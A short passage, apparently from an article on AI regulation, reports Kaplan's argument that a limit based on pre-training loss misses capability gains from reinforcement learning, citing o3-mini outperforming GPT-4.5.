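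Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss measures a model after pre-training, before reinforcement learning improves it. Those improvements can be large. In 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini beat the far larger GPT-4.5 at mathematics and code. A lab that obeyed a limit on loss could therefore still make its models more capable with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August.
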